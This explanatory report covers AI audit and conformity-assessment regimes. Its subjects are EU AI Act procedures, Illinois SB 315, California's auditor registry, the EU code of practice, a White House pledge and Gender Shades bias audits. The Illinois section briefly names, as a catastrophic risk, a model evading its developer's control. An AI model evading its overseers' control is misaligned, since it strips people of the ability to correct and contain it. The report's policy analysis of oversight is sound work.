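### The case against relying on audits at all

The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that even honest and competent audits can strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain, because they require companies to follow procedures but not to change their business. A large company can treat the procedures as an ordinary business expense. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have also built their own auditing tools, which gives the industry a leading role in deciding what an audit looks for.

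Industry groups have good reason to prefer this voluntary approach to firm rules. At a 2022 US House of Representatives hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks instead.

On this view, audits leave out the most important questions. The AI Now Institute quotes an earlier critique by Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" An auditor of the CV-screening tool would ask whether it treats groups equally, but probably not whether employers should be allowed to reject people by software, or whether one vendor should screen applicants for half the employers in a city. Those questions call for structural remedies, such as bans or action against concentrated market power. The institute fears that campaigners and officials who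 put their effort into audits will have less left for these remedies.

The criticism of what audits leave out is right, but the claim that audits displace stronger measures is harder to establish. The AI Now Institute shows that companies favour voluntary frameworks and that policymakers have given audits a lot of attention, but not that policymakers would otherwise have passed bans. A legislature can require audits of some systems and prohibit others.

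### Facts for other remedies, and practice for later laws

Defenders of audits reply that bans and lawsuits need evidence, which auditors can supply. The AI Now Institute partly agrees, describing *Gender Shades*, ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and an audit of live facial recognition in London as crucial in spurring advocacy. But those auditors had no contract with the companies or agencies they examined, so their success is weak evidence about the audits that companies commission. Even audits by outsiders don't reliably bring results. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with work by journalists, regulators, consultants and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

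Internal audits can contribute evidence too, if the records survive and somebody has the power to demand them. The file that Raji and colleagues propose would show an investigator which risks the staff knew about and what they decided to do about them. The AI Now Institute suggests that requiring companies to publish similar evidence, on how they develop and oversee their algorithms, might achieve more than technical tests alone.

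Schiff and colleagues also defend voluntary auditing because it gives companies and auditors practice before laws are in place. Many companies don't know what data their models use or who made the important design decisions, and auditors spend much of their time helping them build basic records. One British auditor said that her clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits". Schiff and colleagues therefore think it would be premature to dismiss the field because it falls short of the standards of financial auditing. They would count it as a failure if it never developed independent external auditing and continued to rely largely on consulting.

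Their 2022 interviews also suggest that voluntary auditing depends heavily on the prospect of regulation. Auditors cited this prospect most often as a reason for companies to seek an audit, ahead of reputation. One American auditor said companies talked about AI ethics without budgeting for it because there was no "well-defined regulation".

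## Where does the law make conformity assessment a condition of sale?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will soon require makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the maker carries out the assessment itself.

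The obligation has not taken effect. The first high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### From requirements to CE mark

The list, in Annex III of the Act, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Act calls a company that puts a system on the market its provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system has to go through these steps:

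1. **Meet the requirements.** The provider manages the system's risks, controls the quality of its data, makes it keep logs, gives deployers instructions and lets people oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. The company itself needs a quality management system.
2. **Write the technical file.** This describes how the provider built and tested the system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors have to accept.
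3. **Assess conformity.** The provider or an outside body checks the system and the file against the requirements.
4. **Sign a declaration.** The provider states that the system complies and takes legal responsibility for the statement.
5. **Add the CE mark.** These are the letters found on toys and kettles. For software, they can appear on screen. Providers of most listed systems also enter them in an EU database.
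6. **Keep watching.** The provider collects data on how the system performs in use and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

A provider that substantially modifies a system must return to step 3. Under the Act's rules, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment.

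### Who does the assessing?

The Act has two procedures for the listed uses. One is internal control, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines the technical file, and confirms that its design process and planned monitoring match the file. In ISO's terms, this is a first-party assessment ending in a declaration.

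The other procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the management system and the technical file, then continues to monitor the management system. The annex gives it more access than most voluntary auditors get. It can see the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If all other reasonable means fail, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for a listed use lasts up to four years.

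| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven listed areas, including employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

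Self-assessment is sometimes possible in the last row too, because some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding AI to the product does not remove this option, as long as the manufacturer also applies standards (or equivalent Commission specifications) covering the AI Act's requirements. Machinery now has a separate track, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

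AI systems will therefore often carry a CE mark without the involvement of an outside certifier, known as a notified body. If one took part, its identification number follows the letters "CE", so buyers can tell.

The provider also first decides whether a system in a listed area is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that only carry out a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must register the system and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

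### The CV-screening tool

The hypothetical vendor of CV-screening software cannot use that exemption. Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The vendor's software does this by scoring candidates.

The vendor first identifies the tool's risks. Its engineers might find that the tool marks down career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers. They would then change how it treats gaps in a CV. Next, they test the tool on applications like those it will receive. The retailers in the earlier audit had not recorded disability. The Act lets providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers such as the retailers, but does not oblige them to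 use it.

Suppose the vendor again finds an impact ratio of 0.82 for women. The Act sets no minimum, so the vendor has to decide whether 0.82 is good enough and give its reasons in the file. It then signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and starts selling, without needing anyone outside the company to agree with its reasoning.

An authority may later ask for the file and disagree with the vendor's assessment. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model in a way it did not foresee in its first assessment, and the change affects compliance, it must assess the tool again, but it still does the assessment itself.

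### A face-recognition system

Now suppose that another company sells software that helps casinos recognise banned gamblers on camera. The Act classes this as remote biometric identification. (Software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face lock, is not on the list.)

The company can assess the software itself only if harmonised standards cover the requirements and it has applied them in full. It could not meet this condition with the standards available in late 2026, so it would have to hire a notified body. It may choose any body designated for this kind of system. If it sold the software to the police instead, a public market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

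The assessor's hardest question is likely to be how many mistakes are acceptable. Imagine that 10,000 people visit a casino in one evening and 20 of them are banned. The software recognises 90% of the banned gamblers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It raises 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so more than a third of the people whom staff stop have done nothing wrong:

10 / (18 + 10) ≈ 36%.

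The same software has an error rate of 0.1%, which sounds appropriate, and a false-alert share of 36%, which may not. The notified body would also want separate error rates for different groups, since nearly all of the 10 people wrongly stopped might be from one group. Without a standard, the company and the notified body have to decide between themselves what "appropriate" means.

Once standards exist, the company can follow them and choose internal control instead of an outside check. Standards may therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems, even if they make the remaining checks more consistent.

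### How a standard acquires legal force

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to draft a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews the draft and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which have to show that the system does not meet those requirements.

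Providers can prove compliance without following the harmonised standard, but this takes more work and is riskier, so most will probably follow it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute, because only standards cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity.

This gives the committees that write standards a great deal of influence, including over how much unfairness job applicants should have to accept. A standard on bias might require an impact ratio of at least 0.80, which would in practice become the threshold for hiring tools across the EU. It might require tests by sex and age but not by disability. Or it might let each provider choose and justify its own measure, which would leave the decision to the CV-screening vendor again.

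The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the public cannot see who makes these choices, because the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission replied, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct.

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more open. The Commission had earlier told the complainant that participants shared the minutes and the list among themselves, and had cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing the minutes. The Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission had the expertise to review the finished standards,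 and whether it would replace deficient ones with its own "common specifications".

The Commission's review is a safeguard, because a standard creates no presumption of conformity unless it is cited. But a reviewer who sees only the final text may not learn which alternatives the committee rejected, or whose interests they would have served. Copyright in the standards seems a weak reason to withhold this information from the public, given how much legal effect they have.

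### Standards and assessors in late 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two organisations adopted an exceptional package of measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the package also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus.

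The first standard appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development a week later.

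EN 18286 covers the CV-screening vendor's duty to have a quality management system, and it will help the vendor organise its testing and record-keeping. However, it does not give the vendor a presumption that its tool is accurate or its data adequate.

Assessors are also scarce. The Omnibus attributes the postponement partly to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, a news item from early 2026, reports that the German testing company DEKRA is the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accredited bodies must still be designated by an EU state before they can issue certificates under the Act.

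The Omnibus is meant to speed this up. For example, an assessor of medical devices can apply for designation under the device rules and the AI Act at the same time, where the device rules allow a joint application. Bodies already notified under product laws may assess AI in those products for now if their notification covered certain competence and independence requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New codes specify what each body may assess, with separate codes for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

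Many systems will escape the first deadline. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A vendor that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AI developers update their products often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it gives vendors a reason to launch early and to avoid describing later changes as significant.

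### Should providers assess themselves?

The first argument for self-assessment is that there are too few assessors. If every hiring tool, exam-marking system and credit-scoring model needed a notified body, providers would face long waits, and small companies would struggle most with the fees. The assessors might also do the job badly. A recital of the AI Act gives a version of this second reason, noting that existing certifiers are experienced in product safety, where the risks are different. It calls the limit on outside assessment suitable for "an initial phase".

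Self-assessment can also improve products without outside review. The vendor that noticed the problem with career breaks did so because it had to write down its risks. Authorities can hold a company to what it states in its signed declaration and file. For a large company, breaching a provider's obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The case against is that the assessor wants to sell the product. The earlier arithmetic for certificates shows what this does to the mark's value as evidence. Suppose again that 70% of hiring tools are sound, and that providers pass all the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. The probability that a marked tool is sound is then

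0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 74%,

compared with 88% for the certifier in the earlier example. If the work of self-assessment led enough vendors to fix their tools to raise the share of sound ones to 80%, the figure would be about 83%. The procedure's main benefit would then come from repairs and not from keeping bad tools off the market. (These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones before the rules apply.)

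Fines deter careless providers only if authorities check. If thorough testing would cost a vendor €150,000 and the fine for skipping it would be €1.5 million, skipping it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Rejected applicants are unlikely to raise that chance much, because one person's rejection reveals little about a tool's bias.

Self-assessment is a defensible start while there are few competent assessors, but it is a poor permanent arrangement for hiring tools, whose faults are hard for the people affected to see. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other seven listed areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control has worked, the Commission will need evidence from outside the companies, such as a random sample of technical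 files that authorities have checked by repeating the tests.

### Where certification stays voluntary

South Korea regulates similar systems without making certification a condition of sale. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties such as risk management and human oversight on companies that supply "high-impact" AI. This category includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. Under the law, these companies should try to obtain verification or certification beforehand, and public bodies must give priority to products that have it. A vendor could sell a CV-screening tool without a certificate, though it might lose government contracts.

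The United Kingdom has no general law that makes conformity assessment a condition of selling AI systems. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance focuses on assessors, with plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund. British employers must still obey discrimination law, but a vendor needs no AI certificate to sell them a hiring tool.

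Buyers can use a voluntary certificate to compare vendors in a way that a compulsory mark does not allow. Once the EU rules apply fully, every new high-risk system legally on sale will carry the CE mark, so an employer choosing between ten hiring tools will not be able to use it to tell a careful vendor from one that barely complied. In South Korea or Britain, where certification is voluntary, an employer may find that only three of the ten vendors have paid for an outside check. The weakness of the voluntary approach is that the other seven can still sell their tools without one.

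Vendors in both countries will have to follow the EU procedure if they want European customers. In the amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union".

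## Where does law or policy call for an outside audit?

Illinois is the first US state to require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Most other measures from 2025 and 2026 stop short of this. California has two new laws on AI auditors, but neither makes any developer hire one. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for outside testing, with exceptions, and six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. (Two older laws require outside audits in other fields: New York City's for automated hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act for very large online platforms.)

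| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an outside check | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Nobody, unless they choose to | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX |
| Against what | Duties on safety planning and disclosure, including the developer's own safety framework | State law | The systemic risks that the developer has to assess | Not stated in the published deadlines |
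| By whom | An independent third party with expertise in frontier safety | A registered auditor, from 2029 | Qualified independent evaluators | An external auditor that the company hires |
| How often | Every year | No set interval | For each new model, unless an exception applies | Not stated |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing, unless the company publishes it | At most a summary | Not stated |
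| After a bad result | The Attorney General can sue over the breach | The auditor tells the company; a court may consider the audit | The developer has to take it into account and report it to the EU's AI Office | A board committee may review it |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for designated auditors by 1 January 2028; registry by 1 January 2029 | Duties since August 2025 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

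### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Most of Illinois's law follows a template that California and New York had already adopted, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three states require frontier developers to publish information about how they manage serious risks, and Illinois adds an outside audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from disclosure to verification, because someone outside the company now has to check what it discloses.

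Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the computing power used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. But a company that built an equally capable model with less computing power would not need an audit, however dangerous the model was.

From January 2028, the developers it covers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model might do so, for example, by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

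The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, so an auditor could find full compliance with an undemanding framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness. The Illinois auditor must also examine the company's internal controls closely, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. But the audit does not cover the law's rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

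Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone with biological weapons before staff use it widely. The auditor asks for the records of five models and finds that staff had used two of the models for weeks before the tests. The audit report must describe this deviation, give the company's reasons for it and include any recommendations for improvement.

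Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can make them read it on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder to check the auditors' reasoning later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, but the law gives them no general right to the full one. If officials suspected that a redaction hid a serious finding, they would need another legal way to get the full text. The company must keep the full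 report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A bad report carries no penalty by itself, but the Attorney General can sue over violations it reveals, such as the company's failure to follow its own framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a company that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their second assurance level at $1 million or more, so skipping a first audit could save a company as much as it would risk in penalties. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that amount. The largest developers would probably worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

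The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, but AI auditing has no such standards yet. Unless some appear by 2028, each auditor will have to choose a method and explain it in the report, which may make audits of different developers hard to compare.

### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, though CIO Dive describes the two as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. SB 813 does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 places its duties on auditors.

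SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Like an accreditor, the agency must consider whether applicants employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

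The bill's 2025 draft, summarised in BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers legal incentives to take part. A later draft, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for assessing AI systems: a minimum based on state law, and a more demanding one based on best practice. The final law has no commission and no certificate for models.

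AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an academic who tests a chatbot from outside and publishes the results would probably not need to register.

Registered auditors must give the client a signed report that discloses any gaps in their evidence or access, and must keep their records for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry. The law does not require anyone to publish the audit report. Auditors have to describe their methods, but the agency does not have to test them, so registration is not evidence of quality. The registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

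The two laws may still help other states by producing more competent auditors. But developers will need auditors for Illinois from the day California's criteria are due, a year before the registry has to open.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on such bills.)

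### The EU code: outside testing, with two exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, but it does not require outside evaluators. Companies that choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for these risks, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators measure what a model can do but, unlike the Illinois auditors, do not have to check whether the company keeps its promises.

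A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might use this exception. The exception should not cover a new model that is better than its predecessors at dangerous tasks.

The other exception is for a company that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An exception like this was probably unavoidable because few organisations can do the work. But a company could offer evaluators too little time or access, find that none accept, and then claim it had searched.

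The results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company that used no outside evaluators has to explain why. The public may get only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Signing the code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, so the code puts more pressure on them than a simple pledge would.

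### Six companies' promise to the White House

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

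The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each of the six companies has now agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

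The companies have promised to hire auditors a month before their own standards are due, although auditors need criteria to audit against. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and letting the work continue for years. None of the listed commitments requires a company to publish the findings or give the auditor any particular kind of access.

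The pledge could still bring some companies their first broad outside examination. It may change less for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had already let METR examine their internal models in early 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the pledge as nonbinding, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

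### What an audit does in law

Depending on the law, a company may have to disclose the result of an audit, a court may treat the audit as evidence that the company took reasonable care, or the company may need the audit before it can operate.

Illinois relies mainly on disclosure. The company must publish the findings, and customers, journalists and the Attorney General can then act on them. Injured people cannot sue under the law itself, but it leaves their existing legal rights unchanged, so a lawyer in an ordinary negligence case could probably use a published audit report as a source of evidence.

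In California, an audit may matter most as evidence that a company took reasonable care. People who sue for negligence generally have to show that the defendant did not. Under SB 813, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the developer. If the developer shows that an auditor examined its safeguards against hacking three months earlier, the jury can count this in the developer's favour. The patients' lawyers might reply that the auditor tested an older version. They might also find that the auditor had warned about the weakness the criminals used, and then the audit could do the developer more harm than good.

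A law could give audits more weight, for instance by presuming that a developer with a good audit took reasonable care. More developers would then want an audit, but they would also have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor, and a careless audit would make it harder for injured people to win compensation. California's weaker rule seems right while auditors lack agreed standards, since it lets a court ask how good the audit was. But California does not require an audit, so a developer that expects bad findings may choose not to have one.

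Making an audit a condition of operating is the strongest of the three. New York City's law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a recent bias audit. The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems will be a similar condition.

None of the new measures for frontier models works this way. From January 2027, the Illinois law will bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A developer whose auditor had found serious breaches could keep releasing models.

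A yearly audit would be a poor basis for deciding whether to allow a release, because a developer might launch a model in February and replace it before the auditor reports in December. To make release depend on an outside check, a law would have to require an examination of each important model before launch. Such an examination can prevent harm that auditors might otherwise only explain months later. But there are few qualified auditors, so the requirement could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

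### One rulebook or many?

The AI industry usually objects that state laws will make companies satisfy many slightly different sets of rules. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, also describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. By 2029, a developer might need an auditor with the expertise Illinois requires, a place on California's registry and perhaps a Virginia licence, as well as separate evaluators for the EU. Each extra engagement would take time from the same small group of experts.

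Supporters reply that the states are converging. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the Illinois, California and New York laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

The new laws are also meant to limit duplication. Illinois bars its cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. It will let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent requirements, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because it imposes no requirements. California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done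 to meet similar requirements elsewhere.

The supporters' reply is convincing for the disclosure rules, which the three states share. It is less relevant to audits, because only Illinois, of the three, requires them, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes. Developers therefore do not face conflicting audit duties in those states for now. Conflicts are more likely over who may act as an auditor, if California and Virginia set different qualifications.

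Business groups have also objected to the timing. At a July 2025 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no audit standards, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The final timetable partly addresses this objection, since the state's criteria for designated auditors are due a year before the registry. But those criteria apply to the auditors, and someone still has to write standards for the audits themselves.

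Congress could replace the state rules with a national one, and the proposals before it differ greatly in strength. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The government would be the examiner, rather than an outside auditor. Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would instead have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

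Another proposal is an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit that most American stockbroking firms have to join. It writes rules for its members, sends its own examiners to inspect them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules.

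A similar body for AI could write one set of standards for the whole country and update them faster than a legislature could. Developers would also no longer choose their own examiners, as they do under the Illinois law and the White House accord. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and an AI version might have ten. Those few rivals would fund the body that inspects them and supply much of its expertise, so they could easily keep its rules weak. Membership would have to be compulsory so that a company couldn't leave after a bad inspection. The government agency overseeing the body would also need enough technical staff of its own to recognise and reject weak rules.

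## Do developers fix what outside auditors find?

Developers often fix a fault that outsiders have measured and made public, at least when the repair doesn't threaten the product. The best evidence comes from facial analysis, where researchers tested the same companies' software before and after telling the companies about its errors. The other evidence on audits not required by law is mostly single cases, and for the most capable AI models it comes largely from the developers.

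### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, under the brand name Face++, sold these programs to other businesses for use in their own products. The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2017 with the same access as any customer.

The collections of faces then available for such tests showed mostly lighter-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in another, so a program could fail on many darker faces and still score well on average. To address this, Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.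 About 46% of the people had darker skin and 45% were women.

The programs mislabelled between 6% and 12% of all the faces. But they mislabelled 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. Skin colour alone did not explain the errors, since Megvii's program mislabelled only 0.7% of the darker-skinned men.

On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them, following the computer security custom of privately warning the maker of a flaw before publishing. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named the companies. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the private warning, just before the researchers presented their paper at a conference. Microsoft released its new version after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

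Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. They added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The table gives the percentage of detected faces that each program mislabelled.

| Program | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
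|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Megvii | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 |

The benchmark contains about 270 darker-skinned women. IBM's program mislabelled roughly 94 of them before and 46 after, while Microsoft's errors fell from 56 to 4. Drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. All five programs still had their highest error rate on this group, but Microsoft and Megvii had nearly closed the gap with the other groups.

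### Did naming the companies make the difference?

In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those of the three named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving as fast as Microsoft and Megvii, Amazon and Kairos should have had lower error rates. This suggests that the audit sped up the repairs.

This comparison is not a controlled experiment, mainly because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved a lot from a worse start. A program that guessed at random would be wrong about half the time, so Amazon's error rate could in principle have fallen from 50% to 31%. That would be an improvement of 19 points, similar to IBM's 18 and Microsoft's 19. Nothing suggests that Amazon's program had been that bad, but we can't rule it out without 2017 data.

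Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first study. So Kairos, at least, knew about the problem and had a reason to work on it.

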